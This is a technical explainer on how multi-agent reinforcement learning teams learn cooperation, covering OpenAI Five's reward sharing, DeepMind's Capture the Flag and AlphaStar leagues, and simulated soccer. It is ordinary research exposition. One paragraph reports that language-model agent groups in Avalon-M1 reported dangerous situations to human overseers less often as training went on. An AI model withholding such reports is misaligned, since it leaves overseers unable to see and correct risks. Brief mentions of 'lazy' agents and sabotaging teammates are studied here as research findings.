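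Up to a rating of about 125, the run with $\tau = 0$ learned fastest. Runs with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 was the quickest to reach 150 and 175. The best value of $\tau$ rose as the agents improved, which fits OpenAI's reasoning. Berner and colleagues supposed that 1.0 would be best later in training, but did not test this. A rating of 175 is 79 points short of the version that beat the champions, and agents may learn much of what makes a good Dota 2 team in between. The researchers did not have the resources to repeat every experiment, though four repeats of their standard run differed by only about 2 points.

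All five heroes received the rewards for towers, barracks and victory at every setting, so even $\tau = 0$ does not test pure selfishness, although the paper describes it as every hero for itself. The comparison therefore shows how far to share rewards for gold, experience and survival among heroes that already have several goals in common. It measures only wins, so a faster run may have had better teamwork or just better fighters.

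Rerun almost always beat OpenAI Five, even though only OpenAI Five had trained with full sharing. Rerun's team spirit began to rise from 0.3 to 0.8 after 13 days. A further rise to 1.0 was planned, but Rerun matched OpenAI Five before then, and training stopped at 0.8. Very strong play is therefore possible without the final step to full sharing. What that step would have added is unknown, because Rerun also differed in many other ways, above all in having the final game and network from the beginning.

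An item called Divine Rapier caused trouble in Rerun but not in the original run. The Rapier is valuable, but its owner drops it on dying, and any ally or enemy can pick it up. Rerun's rating dropped as its heroes began to use the item, and resumed its rise when the researchers banned it. Berner and colleagues suspect that the Rapier made rewards more erratic and therefore harder to predict. In the original run, the item was added only after team spirit had reached 1, the setting at which teammates share rewards fully. Full sharing would remove the variation caused by the item passing between teammates, which might explain the difference between the runs, but no experiment has isolated this effect.

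### Rewarding only the result

In another small run, OpenAI removed the shaped rewards and rewarded the agents only for winning or losing. All five heroes then receive the same reward whatever $\tau$ is, so this is the closest OpenAI came to training on a team game's payoff alone. The researchers also had to give the agents a time horizon of an hour instead of three minutes.

The run reached a TrueSkill of 155, enough to beat the hand-written program consistently, but it needed far more games than the run with shaped rewards. Berner and colleagues watched its matches and judged that it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. One would expect learning to begin there, since late fights come closest to the run's only reward. This coordination is the project's best evidence that teamwork can appear without individual rewards, although the researchers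 judged it only by watching games and did not measure it.

Some of the slowdown comes from the long wait for the result and would occur even without teammates. In 2018 OpenAI reported the same experiment in one-against-one Dota 2, where rewarding only the result made training about ten times slower and the agent reached a rating of 70 instead of 90. Each side had a single hero, so the large delay could not have come from uncertainty about which teammate had earned the reward.

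With shaped rewards, an agent can get better at earning points without getting better at winning. For example, the experiment with random team spirit left 128 learned numbers in the network that no longer carried any information. When a team member happened to set them to zero, the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one. Training had missed this improvement, probably because it barely changed the shaped reward.

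### Five heroes in one lane

Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases in Dota 2, and human teams usually spread out across them early in the game to collect the gold and experience on each. At one stage, OpenAI's agents tended to stay together in a single lane and fight anyone who came. Berner and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, meaning a habit that small changes do not improve. Five heroes together win fights and collect the points quickly, but they lose the resources in the other two lanes, which matter more in the long run.

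The problem was that the heroes moved as a group all the time. Moving as a group is not a mistake in itself, and OpenAI listed a push by all five heroes among the advanced strategies that its agents had learned by June 2018. The heroes were coordinated, in that they all did the same thing, but they had settled on a poor way to coordinate.

To break the habit, OpenAI assigned each hero a random subset of the lanes at the start of each training game and penalized it for leaving them until a randomly chosen time in the game. Outside training, heroes could go anywhere. Berner and colleagues later compared small training runs with and without the assignments and found little benefit. The agents might have stopped crowding without the assignments, or later changes to the set-up may have fixed the problem. The comparison covered only early training with the later set-up, so it cannot show whether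 the assignments helped when OpenAI introduced them.

### Later experiments on individual and shared reward

*Megaverse* (2021), which introduced a fast 3D simulator, tested the same trade-off without an opposing team. It raised team spirit from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps of training in eight tasks for two or four agents. Sharing rewards helped in only one task, where agents stacked boxes into a tower and earned more for higher boxes. Without sharing, they competed for the points, and four agents did worse than one. In the other tasks, sharing made no difference or lowered the score. Agents that explored a maze or collected objects could do well while ignoring one another, so a shared reward mostly added noise.

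Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the smallest amount of reward sharing that makes selfish agents cooperate. Each agent kept a fraction $s$ of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. This is equivalent to the team-spirit formula, with $s = 1 - \tau(n-1)/n$ for $n$ agents. The researchers used mixed-motive games, including one in which seven agents pick apples that stop growing back in any patch they strip bare, and another in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river.

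Cooperation became reliable at $s = 0.29$ in the first game and 0.25 in the second, equivalent to a team spirit just above 0.8 and just below 0.9. In the river game, one agent cleaned full-time and received only its share of the reward from apples the others picked. Full sharing also produced cooperation, but in a follow-up test the partial levels did best in both games. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes credit assignment easier. Their first experiment found no statistically reliable difference between these levels and slightly fuller sharing, so the advantage may be small.

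Teams of language models now face the same problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists the "lazy agent" as a recurring failure under shared reward, in which one agent contributes almost nothing but receives equal credit. The agent gains nothing from laziness, unlike in Holmström's problem, but it gets no clear signal that working would be better. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reduced laziness by estimating how much each agent had influenced the result. *COSAC* (2026), which also estimates individual contributions, had its largest lead over rival methods when the reward depended on the agents agreeing on the right answer, and a smaller lead when the reward was the share of agents that were right.

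Finer credit assignment is not always necessary. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained groups of up to nine language-model agents on one collective reward, without estimating each agent's contribution. Average scores on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training, and the largest groups beat a single agent on most benchmarks. A single agent allowed to write as much text as a whole group recovered about four-fifths of the groups' advantage, so teamwork explains only part of it. In two of three test scenarios, the groups also reported dangerous situations to human overseers less often as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the agents were never rewarded for reporting to anyone outside the group.

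Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) make the sharpest comparison in *s³*, where they trained teams of four copies of a small language model with either a shared or an individual reward. In one task, each agent knew a different number, and the team succeeded if any member listed all four in order. Teams succeeded 93% of the time with a shared reward and 13% with individual rewards. Sending a number helped only the others, so under individual reward many agents stopped sending theirs. In a second task, the agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone, and teams did about equally well with either kind of reward. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, but the gap in the first task is too large to dismiss easily.

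Dota 2 teammates share their vision, so a hero has little private information to withhold, and it can earn gold and experience by itself. This may be why individual rewards worked so well early in OpenAI's training. Later, a hero can withhold other things, such as gold that a stronger teammate could use better or its own life in a fight that the team needs to win. OpenAI gradually removed the incentive to do so by raising team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during training, and started low to make credit assignment easier. The training shows how agents can learn to coordinate as their interests are aligned, but it doesn't show whether heroes that kept their own rewards to the end would have learned to help one another.

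## Training experiments: changing teammates and learned rewards in Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, DeepMind trained 30 separate agents that played with and against one another, and used an evolutionary procedure to adjust how much reward each agent received for events such as picking up a flag. In Dota 2, by contrast, OpenAI's engineers set the reward for each event by hand, and all five heroes on a team ran the same network. Jaderberg and colleagues named the Capture the Flag agent For The Win (FTW) in their 2018 preprint. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues published the finished work in *Science* in 2019 as *Human-Level Performance in 3D Multiplayer Games with Population-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

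### Four players from a pool of thirty

Each FTW agent has its own neural network and learns only from the games it plays. Fifteen times a second, it receives an 84-by-84-pixel image and picks one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. It makes 4,500 of these decisions in a five-minute game.

The computer generated a new maze for each indoor game, and outdoor games used hilly maps from a stock of 1,000. Because the positions of the walls, bases and flags changed between games, two agents couldn't coordinate by memorising which corridor each would take, and needed shared habits that worked on maps neither had seen.

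To fill the four places in a game, the system picked one agent at random and then drew three others, favouring those of similar strength. If $P$ is the estimated probability that the first agent beats a candidate, the candidate's weight in the draw was proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(P-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

An evenly matched candidate had a weight of 1, and one that the first agent would beat five times out of six had a weight of 0.14. The system then randomly split the four agents, all different members of the population, into two teams, so a teammate in one game could be an opponent in the next.

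Matching agents by skill kept the outcomes of games uncertain, which gave the agents something to learn from. It also meant an agent seldom had to cover for a much weaker teammate or support a much stronger one. Each agent played about 450,000 games, or more than four years of continuous play.

### Two levels of learning

At the inner level, an agent learns by reinforcement learning to collect its own internal reward. At the outer level, the population changes those rewards to produce more wins. Write $e_t$ for what happens at step $t$, $w_i$ for agent $i$'s table of rewards for events, and $\phi_i$ for its learning settings, such as how large each update to the network is. The two objectives are then

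$$\text{inner: choose the policy } \pi_i \text{ to maximise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w_i(e_t)\Big],$$

$$\text{outer: choose } w_i \text{ and } \phi_i \text{ to maximise } \Pr(\text{agent } i\text{'s team wins}).$$

Both are averages over maps, teammates and opponents. Winning gives an agent no reward at the inner level, whereas OpenAI Five received 5 points for a win. Winning matters only because agents whose teams lose are eventually replaced.

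The reward table covers 13 kinds of event. In comparison runs, the researchers used Quake III Arena's own points for these events as hand-set rewards.

| Event | FTW's starting reward | Quake's default points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | Positive | 6 |
| A teammate captures the flag | Positive | 5 |
| The agent picks up the enemy flag | Positive | 1 |
| The agent returns its own team's flag | Positive | 1 |
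| A teammate picks up or returns a flag (two events) | Positive | 0 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | Positive | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent who doesn't | Positive | 1 |
| An opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag (two events) | Negative | 0 |
| The opponents capture, pick up or return a flag (three events) | Negative | 0 |

The designers gave each event a sign and multiplied it by a random number between 0.1 and 10, so the agents started out with different rewards. Later changes made a reward 20% larger or smaller, so its sign never changed. The designers therefore decided which events were good or bad, and evolution adjusted only how much each one counted. DeepMind's blog post by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), *Capture the Flag*, overstates the case when it describes the agents as learning "all from a single reinforcement signal per match".

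The table also determines how far teammates' interests agree during training. Under Quake's points, a player gets 6 for its own capture and 5 for its partner's, which is a team spirit of about 0.9 in OpenAI's formula. For pick-ups, returns and tags, the partner gets nothing, so team spirit is 0. FTW's outer level could adjust this balance separately for each event, and two teammates could end up training on different rewards even though they shared the result of the match. The table has no event for a teammate's tags, so rescuing a partner from a fight earned a reward only if it later led to an event in the table.

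Jaderberg and colleagues plotted how three of the 13 rewards changed during training. The reward for picking up the enemy flag started large and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. None of the three concerns a teammate's action, so it remains unclear whether evolution favoured agents with larger rewards for their partner's success.

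### One agent through a cycle

The outer level uses population-based training, which *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced as a general way to tune a network's settings while it learns. Each member of the population trains for a while, then weak members copy strong ones and randomly change some of the copied settings.

Suppose agent A starts with a large reward for tagging and a tiny one for capturing the flag. It learns to chase opponents, and its internal reward climbs, so the inner level is working as intended. But its teams rarely capture anything and keep losing, and A's Elo rating falls. (Elo is a system, borrowed from chess, that turns match results into skill numbers.)

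Every so often, the system compares A with another agent, B. It uses their ratings to estimate how often two As would beat two Bs, assuming that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. If A is rated 1,100 and B 1,200, the estimate is 24%, and the system replaces A's network, rewards and learning settings with copies of B's.

Each copied number has a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. If B's reward for capturing the flag was 2, A's might be 2.4. If the 5% applies to each reward separately, about half of all copies keep all 13 rewards unchanged. A then trains for 1,000 games before it can change its settings again. If the new reward leads to more wins, other agents will copy A; otherwise, A will probably copy another agent.

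The preprint is unclear about how far behind an agent must be before it copies a stronger one. It gives the threshold as an estimated win probability below 70%, which would literally include evenly matched agents. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind gets software agents to work together to beat a multiplayer video game* takes this to mean that the weaker agent's chance of winning is less than 70% of the stronger agent's. If there are no draws, that puts the weaker agent's win probability below about 41%.

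### What each part added

Jaderberg and colleagues trained simpler versions of the agent to find out which parts of the design mattered. They also tested these versions on "fetch", Capture the Flag without opponents, using teams of two copies of the same agent.

| Version | Other players in training | Reward | Memory | Flags per game of fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, result only | Copies of itself | Win or loss | One speed | Not reported |
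| Self-play, hand-set rewards | Copies of itself | Quake's points | One speed | 9 |
| Population, hand-set rewards | Other agents | Quake's points | One speed | 14 |
| FTW without the two-speed memory | Other agents | Evolved | One speed | 23 |
| Full FTW | Other agents | Evolved | Two speeds | 37 |

Synced's *DeepMind AI Reaches Human-Level Performance in Quake III Arena* (2019) reports that the full FTW agent reached an Elo rating of 1,600 in the main game, compared with 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. If a team's rating is the sum of its players' ratings, a pair of FTW agents should beat a pair of strong humans about 97% of the time. In the training curve that Jaderberg and colleagues published in 2019, the agent passed the average human after about 100,000 games and the strong human after about 180,000. Agents trained by self-play with hand-set rewards levelled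 off below the strong humans, while those rewarded only for the game's result stayed near 500, the rating of an agent that acts at random.

The training settings could explain that last failure, so it isn't strong evidence that agents can't learn a team game from its payoff alone. All versions used $\gamma = 0.99$ at 15 steps a second, so a reward one minute away counted for about 0.01% of its size. The final result therefore had almost no effect on what agents learned from most of a match. When OpenAI trained on wins alone in Dota 2, it lengthened the time horizon to an hour, and its agents learned. FTW's outer level avoids the problem because it counts wins over many games without discounting them.

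Moving from self-play to a population raised the fetch score from 9 to 14, but the gain can't be credited to varied teammates and opponents alone. Agents in the population also copied better agents and tuned their learning settings, both of which the researchers had switched off in self-play. Separating the effects would require a run in which agents tune their settings but have copies of themselves as teammates, and none of the published versions does this.

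Evolved rewards brought a larger gain, from 14 to 23, and the two-speed memory raised the score to 37. In that memory, one part of the network updates at every step and the other only every 5 to 20 steps, or roughly once a second. The slow part predicts a summary of the situation that the fast part will use, and training penalises the fast part for departing from it. In *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues (2020) found that adding a slow part doesn't reliably help without extra training objectives of this kind. Their design, which includes such objectives, significantly improved results in Capture the Flag.

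Jaderberg and colleagues treat fetch as a test of cooperation while navigating, and they report that only the full agent learned a particular coordination strategy in the mazes. A well-coordinated pair could, for instance, have one player carry the flag home while the other goes to wait for it to reappear. But a player who navigates faster also brings home more flags, with or without a partner. The comparison lacks a score for one agent playing alone, which would help separate coordination from faster navigation. The full FTW agent did come close to the score of 44 achieved by a version trained only on fetch.

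### Changing partners and copies

In a team of copies such as OpenAI Five, all players share any convention as soon as it arises, which makes coordination easier to learn. Training one network also takes less compute than training 30. An FTW agent had 29 possible partners, all learning separately, so a habit that suited only one of them was of little use. Copying between agents also favoured those whose teams won with many different partners, because the ratings came from mixed teams.

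Changing partners doesn't get rid of conventions, though. Suppose a population of 30 agents plays the toy game, in which two attackers must choose the same wing. If 18 of an agent's 29 partners go left, going left matches 62% of the time and going right 38%. The agent therefore learns to go left, which makes left a better choice for the others, and copying speeds this up. Eventually all 30 may go left, and an agent from another training run that settled on the right would fail with all of them. The population protects an agent against depending on one partner's habits, but not against depending on habits the whole population shares. Testing for that requires outside partners, such as the people who later joined FTW agents in mixed teams.

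Copying also reduces the variety the population is meant to provide, since each copy replaces one network with a duplicate of another. Jaderberg and colleagues list two limits of their method: it is hard to keep a population diverse, and the method is greedy. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains the greediness using the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Good hand-made schedules keep the rate high for much of training, whereas population-based training favours whatever performs best now and can end up with a worse network. Teamwork could suffer in a similar way if a promising way of playing together needs time before it wins games, although the FTW experiments didn't test this.

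### What later methods changed

Most later work on populations of partners belongs to ad hoc teamwork, the study of cooperation with teammates an agent has never trained or planned with. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this research, describes a common two-stage design. Researchers first train a set of teammates, typically in separate runs, then freeze them and train one new agent to play with all of them. Frozen teammates can't gradually adopt the learner's habits, whereas FTW's 30 agents could, and teammates trained in separate runs are more likely to settle on different conventions.

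Researchers have also made the partners more varied on purpose. For two of its populations, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trained eight agents and saved each one a third of the way through training, two-thirds of the way through and at the end. These 24 partners include unskilled ones, which FTW's matchmaking tended to keep away from skilled players. To keep the partners in a third population different, the paper gave them different reward preferences, for example for or against plating ingredients. FTW's agents also began with different rewards, but FTW did this to find the rewards that won and spread them.

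*ConventionPlay* (2026) addresses the left-or-right problem. It groups trained agents by convention, based on which agents play well together, and then trains partners that can each adapt to some of the conventions but not all. The final agent trains with these partners, some of which are much more flexible than others. ROTATE, one of the methods in *JaxAHT*, alternates between training the agent and creating new teammates that target its current weaknesses. These teammates may learn to sabotage the game, so ROTATE uses a training objective meant to discourage sabotage.

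*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) objects that these methods train a policy to respond well to a population without learning a reusable model of what the current partner can do. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out that the vast majority of work in the field gives all teammates the same reward, so we learn little from it about partners who want different things.

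Jaderberg and colleagues describe population-based training among many agents as a foundation of DeepMind's AlphaStar. Unlike the Capture the Flag agents, AlphaStar plays without teammates and meets the other members of its population only as opponents.

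## Training experiments: AlphaStar's league of training partners

Any cooperation in AlphaStar's training has to be between opponents. In self-play, an agent can forget how to beat earlier versions of itself and end up cycling through the same strategies without improving. DeepMind built the league to prevent this.

### Why self-play can go in circles

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by self-play and starts by playing mostly rock. Its next version learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the last is no better than the first. DeepMind describes a similar problem in StarCraft II. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so an agent practises those and drops the rest, which then look even weaker because the agent no longer plays them well.

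In *Google Research Football* (2019), for example, researchers used a football simulator to train agent A against the game's built-in program until A won by about 4 goals a match. They then trained agent B against a frozen copy of A. B beat A by about 12 goals, but its average result against the built-in program was slightly worse than a draw.

Fictitious self-play breaks such cycles by training the agent against all its past versions equally often. Against an opponent that plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, an agent gains nothing by playing one more than the others. But most past versions of a StarCraft agent are weak, and the agent learns little from beating them again.

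### Choosing opponents

Vinyals and colleagues replaced the equal shares with prioritised fictitious self-play. A learning agent $A$ meets the frozen player $B$, drawn from a set of candidates $\mathcal{C}$, with probability

$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}.$$

The function $f$ turns a win rate into a weight. The default is $f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favours the opponents that beat the agent most often, and a larger $p$ makes the preference stronger. The alternative $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$ favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. With four candidates and $p = 2$, the shares of games are:

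| Agent's win rate against the candidate | Equal shares | $f_{\text{hard}}$ | $f_{\text{var}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

The default matters most when one opponent has found a rare trick. Suppose an agent in a league of 100 saved players beats 99 of them 95% of the time and the last one only 10% of the time. Its average win rate is 94%. If it played every opponent equally often, it would meet the last one in 1 game out of 100. Under $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $p = 2$, it meets that opponent in about 77 games out of 100.

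Other researchers have since used the sampling rule in very different contests. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to train drones that chase a moving target, and *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses it in a small strategy game. The rule also gives agents little practice against weak players. The poker system in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) is meant to profit from opponents' mistakes, so its training adds hand-made flawed players to the league.

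### Three kinds of agent

All of AlphaStar's agents began as copies of networks trained to imitate human games. There were three types of agent, which differed in whom they played, when they saved a frozen copy of themselves to the league, and whether they were later reset to the imitation network. The times below are calculated from the reported training speed.

| Type | Opponents | Saves a copy | Starts again |
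|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all saved players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | About every half day | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their older versions if it is losing too often | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after about a day | After every save |
| League exploiter | All saved players | On beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after about half a day | After a save, with 25% probability |

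Suppose a main exploiter discovers an early attack that the main agents can't stop. Once the exploiter wins more than 70% of its games, the system adds a frozen copy of it to the league and resets the exploiter to the imitation network. The main agents play the copy often while they keep losing to it, and less often as they learn to defend. Meanwhile, the exploiter looks for another weakness instead of refining the old attack.

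StarCraft II has three playable races, and DeepMind trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each. These 12 agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in smaller runs, with one map and one race. They rated the main agents in Elo and compared whole leagues by relative population performance, which is the share of games one league can expect to win against another when both use their best mixture of saved players.

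| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Under the paper's rating formula, a 284-point gap means winning about two games in three, a smaller advantage than the same gap would mean in chess. The Elo column is better evidence than the population score that exploiters helped the main agents, because a league's population score can also rise when the exploiters themselves play well. The Elo gain may still somewhat overstate the benefit, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, and a main agent that had practised against league exploiters may have been better prepared for them.

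Another set of runs had no exploiters and varied only how the main agents chose their opponents. The researchers recorded each agent's Elo rating and its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Win rate against hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Prioritised only | 1,273 | About 70% |
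| All past versions equally | 1,143 | About 70% |

Self-play alone produced a strong agent, but it lost more often than it won against at least one earlier version of itself. Adding prioritised games removed most of this forgetting without making the agent weaker. Fictitious self-play came last despite its theoretical guarantees, probably because it played so many games against opponents it could already beat.

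The full league still contained many cycles. Among the players of one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors triples that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. The main agents mostly improved without cycling among themselves.

### When exploiters stop finding weaknesses

The main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents had become robust. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, suggest instead that the exploiters had become too weak to find the flaws that remained. In AlphaStar's published games, some human players beat it easily with a "cannon rush", an early attack with gun towers built near the opponent's base. These losses suggest that the main agent still had serious weaknesses.

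Huang and colleagues gave their exploiters specific strategies to try. Some started from the main agent's latest network and refined a strategy with which it already won often. Others started from the imitation network and worked on a strategy that the main agent carried out badly. After ten days, the researchers compared their main agent with one from their own copy of AlphaStar's league, playing both against every model from the two leagues. The new agent won 44% of games against its most difficult opponent, while the AlphaStar copy won 1% against its own. The new agent had also learned to predict the opponent's strategy and earned rewards for scouting, so its advantage can't be attributed to the exploiters alone.

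The league also depends on scale. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) report that a faithful but smaller copy of it failed. The copy processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed, and within days its main agent had settled on one of two early attacks. Its exploiters would have needed more than ten days between resets to get as much practice as AlphaStar's, and with less practice they could not catch up with the main agent. Han and colleagues instead started some exploiters from networks tuned to particular units or strategies from human games, and others from an earlier exploiter that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent.

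League training also leaves weaknesses that an opponent trained to exploit them can find. In a different two-player game, *Reinforcement Learning* froze the best policy from each of several methods and trained a new exploiter against each. League training made policies harder to exploit, but the exploiters eventually won more than half their games against every policy.

### Are the exploiters cooperating?

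DeepMind's comparison with friends suggests checking how the helper's payoff changes when the other player improves. It rises in a team game but falls for an exploiter. Leaving draws aside, an exploiter that wins 70% of its games against a main agent earns an average of 0.4 points a game. If the main agent learns to defend and wins 70% instead, the exploiter's average drops to −0.4, so the exploiter would earn more if the main agent never learned anything.

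In terms of payoffs, the two are opponents. A human practice partner might hold back a crushing attack until the other player was ready for it, or explain afterwards how to stop it. An exploiter's reward gives it no reason to do either. DeepMind's engineers provided this kind of help instead, through the choice of opponents, the saved copies and the resets. The league is cooperative in the sense that its members do different jobs towards one result, but only the engineers have that result as a goal.

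If helpfulness depended on something like goodwill, making exploiters more hostile should make them worse partners. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, found the opposite in one-against-one sword fights from the video game For Honor. Their exploiter earned the usual reward for winning, plus a bonus for leaving the main agent in positions that the main agent's own network rated as bad:

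$$r_{\text{exploiter}} = r - \alpha \gamma \max_a Q_{\text{main}}(s', a).$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $s'$ is the next position, $Q_{\text{main}}$ is the main agent's estimate of its future reward from each action $a$, and $\alpha$ is a small weight. These exploiters learned to win faster, so they added more counter-strategies to the league in the same time. The main agent that trained against them won 66% to 80% of its fights against the main agents from leagues that used three other kinds of exploiter. Bairamian and colleagues compared only the best of three runs for each kind of exploiter, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

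### Leagues of teammates and leagues of teams

A league can also supply teammates. In *Learning Heterogeneous Agent Cooperation via Multiagent League Training*, Fu, Ai and colleagues (2022) trained a team of two drones and eight ground vehicles of two types against a scripted enemy. In 90% of training games, one of the three types ran an old policy from a league of up to five saved versions, and the other types, running current policies, had to win with these less capable teammates. All ten units shared the team's reward, so an improvement in one helped them all. Fu and colleagues call this league "cooperative" and AlphaStar's "adversarial".

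Their team won 98% of its test games, compared with 88% and 92% for two versions of a standard method. When the researchers mixed the final policies with old ones that had won 20% to 60% of their games, the mixed teams did clearly better than the old teams had. This was easier than joining strangers, because the old partners came from the same training run and each agent's network received a numerical rating of the old policy's skill.

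In football, a league member can be a whole team. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a league for eleven-a-side matches, in which all the players on a team share one network. A main team trained against the saved teams, and a regularly reset exploiter team trained against the newest version of the main team. The researchers left out league exploiters to save computation.

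Resets may matter more for teams than for AlphaStar, because a team can get stuck in a shared habit. In a related run without resets, Song and colleagues began with a team that had learned to beat the built-in program by sending all its players forward. This worked because the program handled the offside rule poorly. Each later team inherited the previous one's network and kept the habit. Eventually each team's players stood around the other's penalty area and nobody defended.

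Xu and colleagues, whose method trains a main team alongside a population of counter-teams, show how self-play can get stuck in a team version of rock-paper-scissors. Two teammates each choose 0 or 1. Two 0s make rock, two 1s make scissors, and one of each makes paper. If both teams always play scissors, a player who switches alone turns the team's scissors into paper, which loses, so neither teammate has a reason to change. If both switched, they would have rock and win. Self-play cycled in the ordinary game, but in the team version it got stuck at scissors.

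A counter-team that starts from scratch against a frozen opponent can learn to play rock, and the main team must then learn to beat it. Counter-teams that inherited an earlier network got stuck playing scissors, like the main team. Teams trained by self-play also got stuck in a three-against-three battle on a grid. They stayed at the edge of the map, because a player who advanced alone faced three enemies and died. Xu and colleagues' teams learned to wait and then attack together. In eleven-a-side football, their team won over 94% of its matches against both the built-in program and an earlier learned team.

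Training partners can also teach habits that work only with them. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) studied drones that race for themselves but all lose if they collide. Four drones that learned together settled on different racing lines and almost never crashed into one another. When each of these policies raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the course on average. Policies trained in a league of past versions and drones trained in other ways completed about 90%. With four drones, training with past versions alone gave about the same result. The more varied league did better only when there were more drones on the track than any policy had met in training.

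## Training experiments: learned teamwork in simulated soccer

AlphaStar played against the other agents in its league, never alongside them. Soccer agents also learn with teammates, and early in training they all tend to chase the ball. Researchers have trained teams that spread out and pass. Some of these teams earned rewards for passing, while others learned to pass because it helped them score.

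### Why players crowd the ball

Suppose one player is about to reach the ball, and a teammate can either chase it too or run into open space in front of the goal. Designers often add a small reward for moving towards the ball, because untrained players would otherwise hardly ever touch it. Say chasing earns the teammate a guaranteed 0.1 and a goal is worth 1. The run earns nothing unless the first player passes, in which case the pair scores half the time. If the first player passes with probability $p$, the run is worth $0.5p$ on average, which is more than chasing earns only when $p$ is above 0.2.

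An untrained player might pass one time in a hundred. A teammate's run into space is then worth only 0.005, so the teammate learns to chase the ball instead. That makes passing useless, because nobody is in open space to receive a pass. Neither player gains by changing alone, just as neither teammate could by switching from scissors in the team version of rock-paper-scissors.

Dropping the reward for chasing doesn't solve the problem. If the players share a reward only for goals, a run that nobody passes to has no effect on the score, so the learning algorithm gets no signal that the run was good. In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty in eleven-a-side matches, where players without the ball get no frequent reward to learn from.

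### Two against two with simple bodies

Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play two-against-two soccer in a physics simulator (*Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, 2019). Each player was a sphere with a head and two fixed arms. It could accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicked the ball by spinning. A match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

The training method came from Capture the Flag. Thirty-two agents learned separately, and population-based training copied the stronger ones and adjusted their rewards. The system drew four agents at random for each match, without regard to skill, so each agent's teammate kept changing. Agents earned rewards for scoring, moving towards the ball and sending it towards the opponents' goal, and lost reward for conceding. They earned nothing for passing or for spreading out from their teammates.

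The agents crowded the ball at first but later spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became much more common. In one test, the researchers placed two opponents in front of the player with the ball and a teammate to one side. An early version of the agent tried to dribble through wherever the teammate stood. In 100 trials per side, it completed 0 passes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. A much later version completed 76 and 56.

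Changes in the rewards may explain how the agents got out of the trap. Once they could move well, population-based training reduced the relative weight of the reward for chasing and gave more weight to goals further in the future. If the reward for chasing in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.02, running into space has a higher expected reward than chasing if the first player passes more than 4% of the time. But the main comparisons didn't include a training run with these rewards at fixed weights, so other changes during training may have mattered more.

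### From motion capture to matches

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) moved on to simulated humanoids with 56 controllable joint movements. The players had to learn to stand up and run before they could learn to pass, so the researchers trained them in three stages.

In the first stage, the researchers recorded an hour and 45 minutes of people acting out soccer scenes, trained a separate policy to imitate each short clip, and combined these policies in a single network, the motor module. From then on, an agent chose a general "motor intention" and the module turned it into joint movements.

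Agents next practised four drills alone: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting and kicking the ball to a target. The researchers then trained a simpler policy to reproduce each skill without seeing the drill's target, which doesn't exist in a match.

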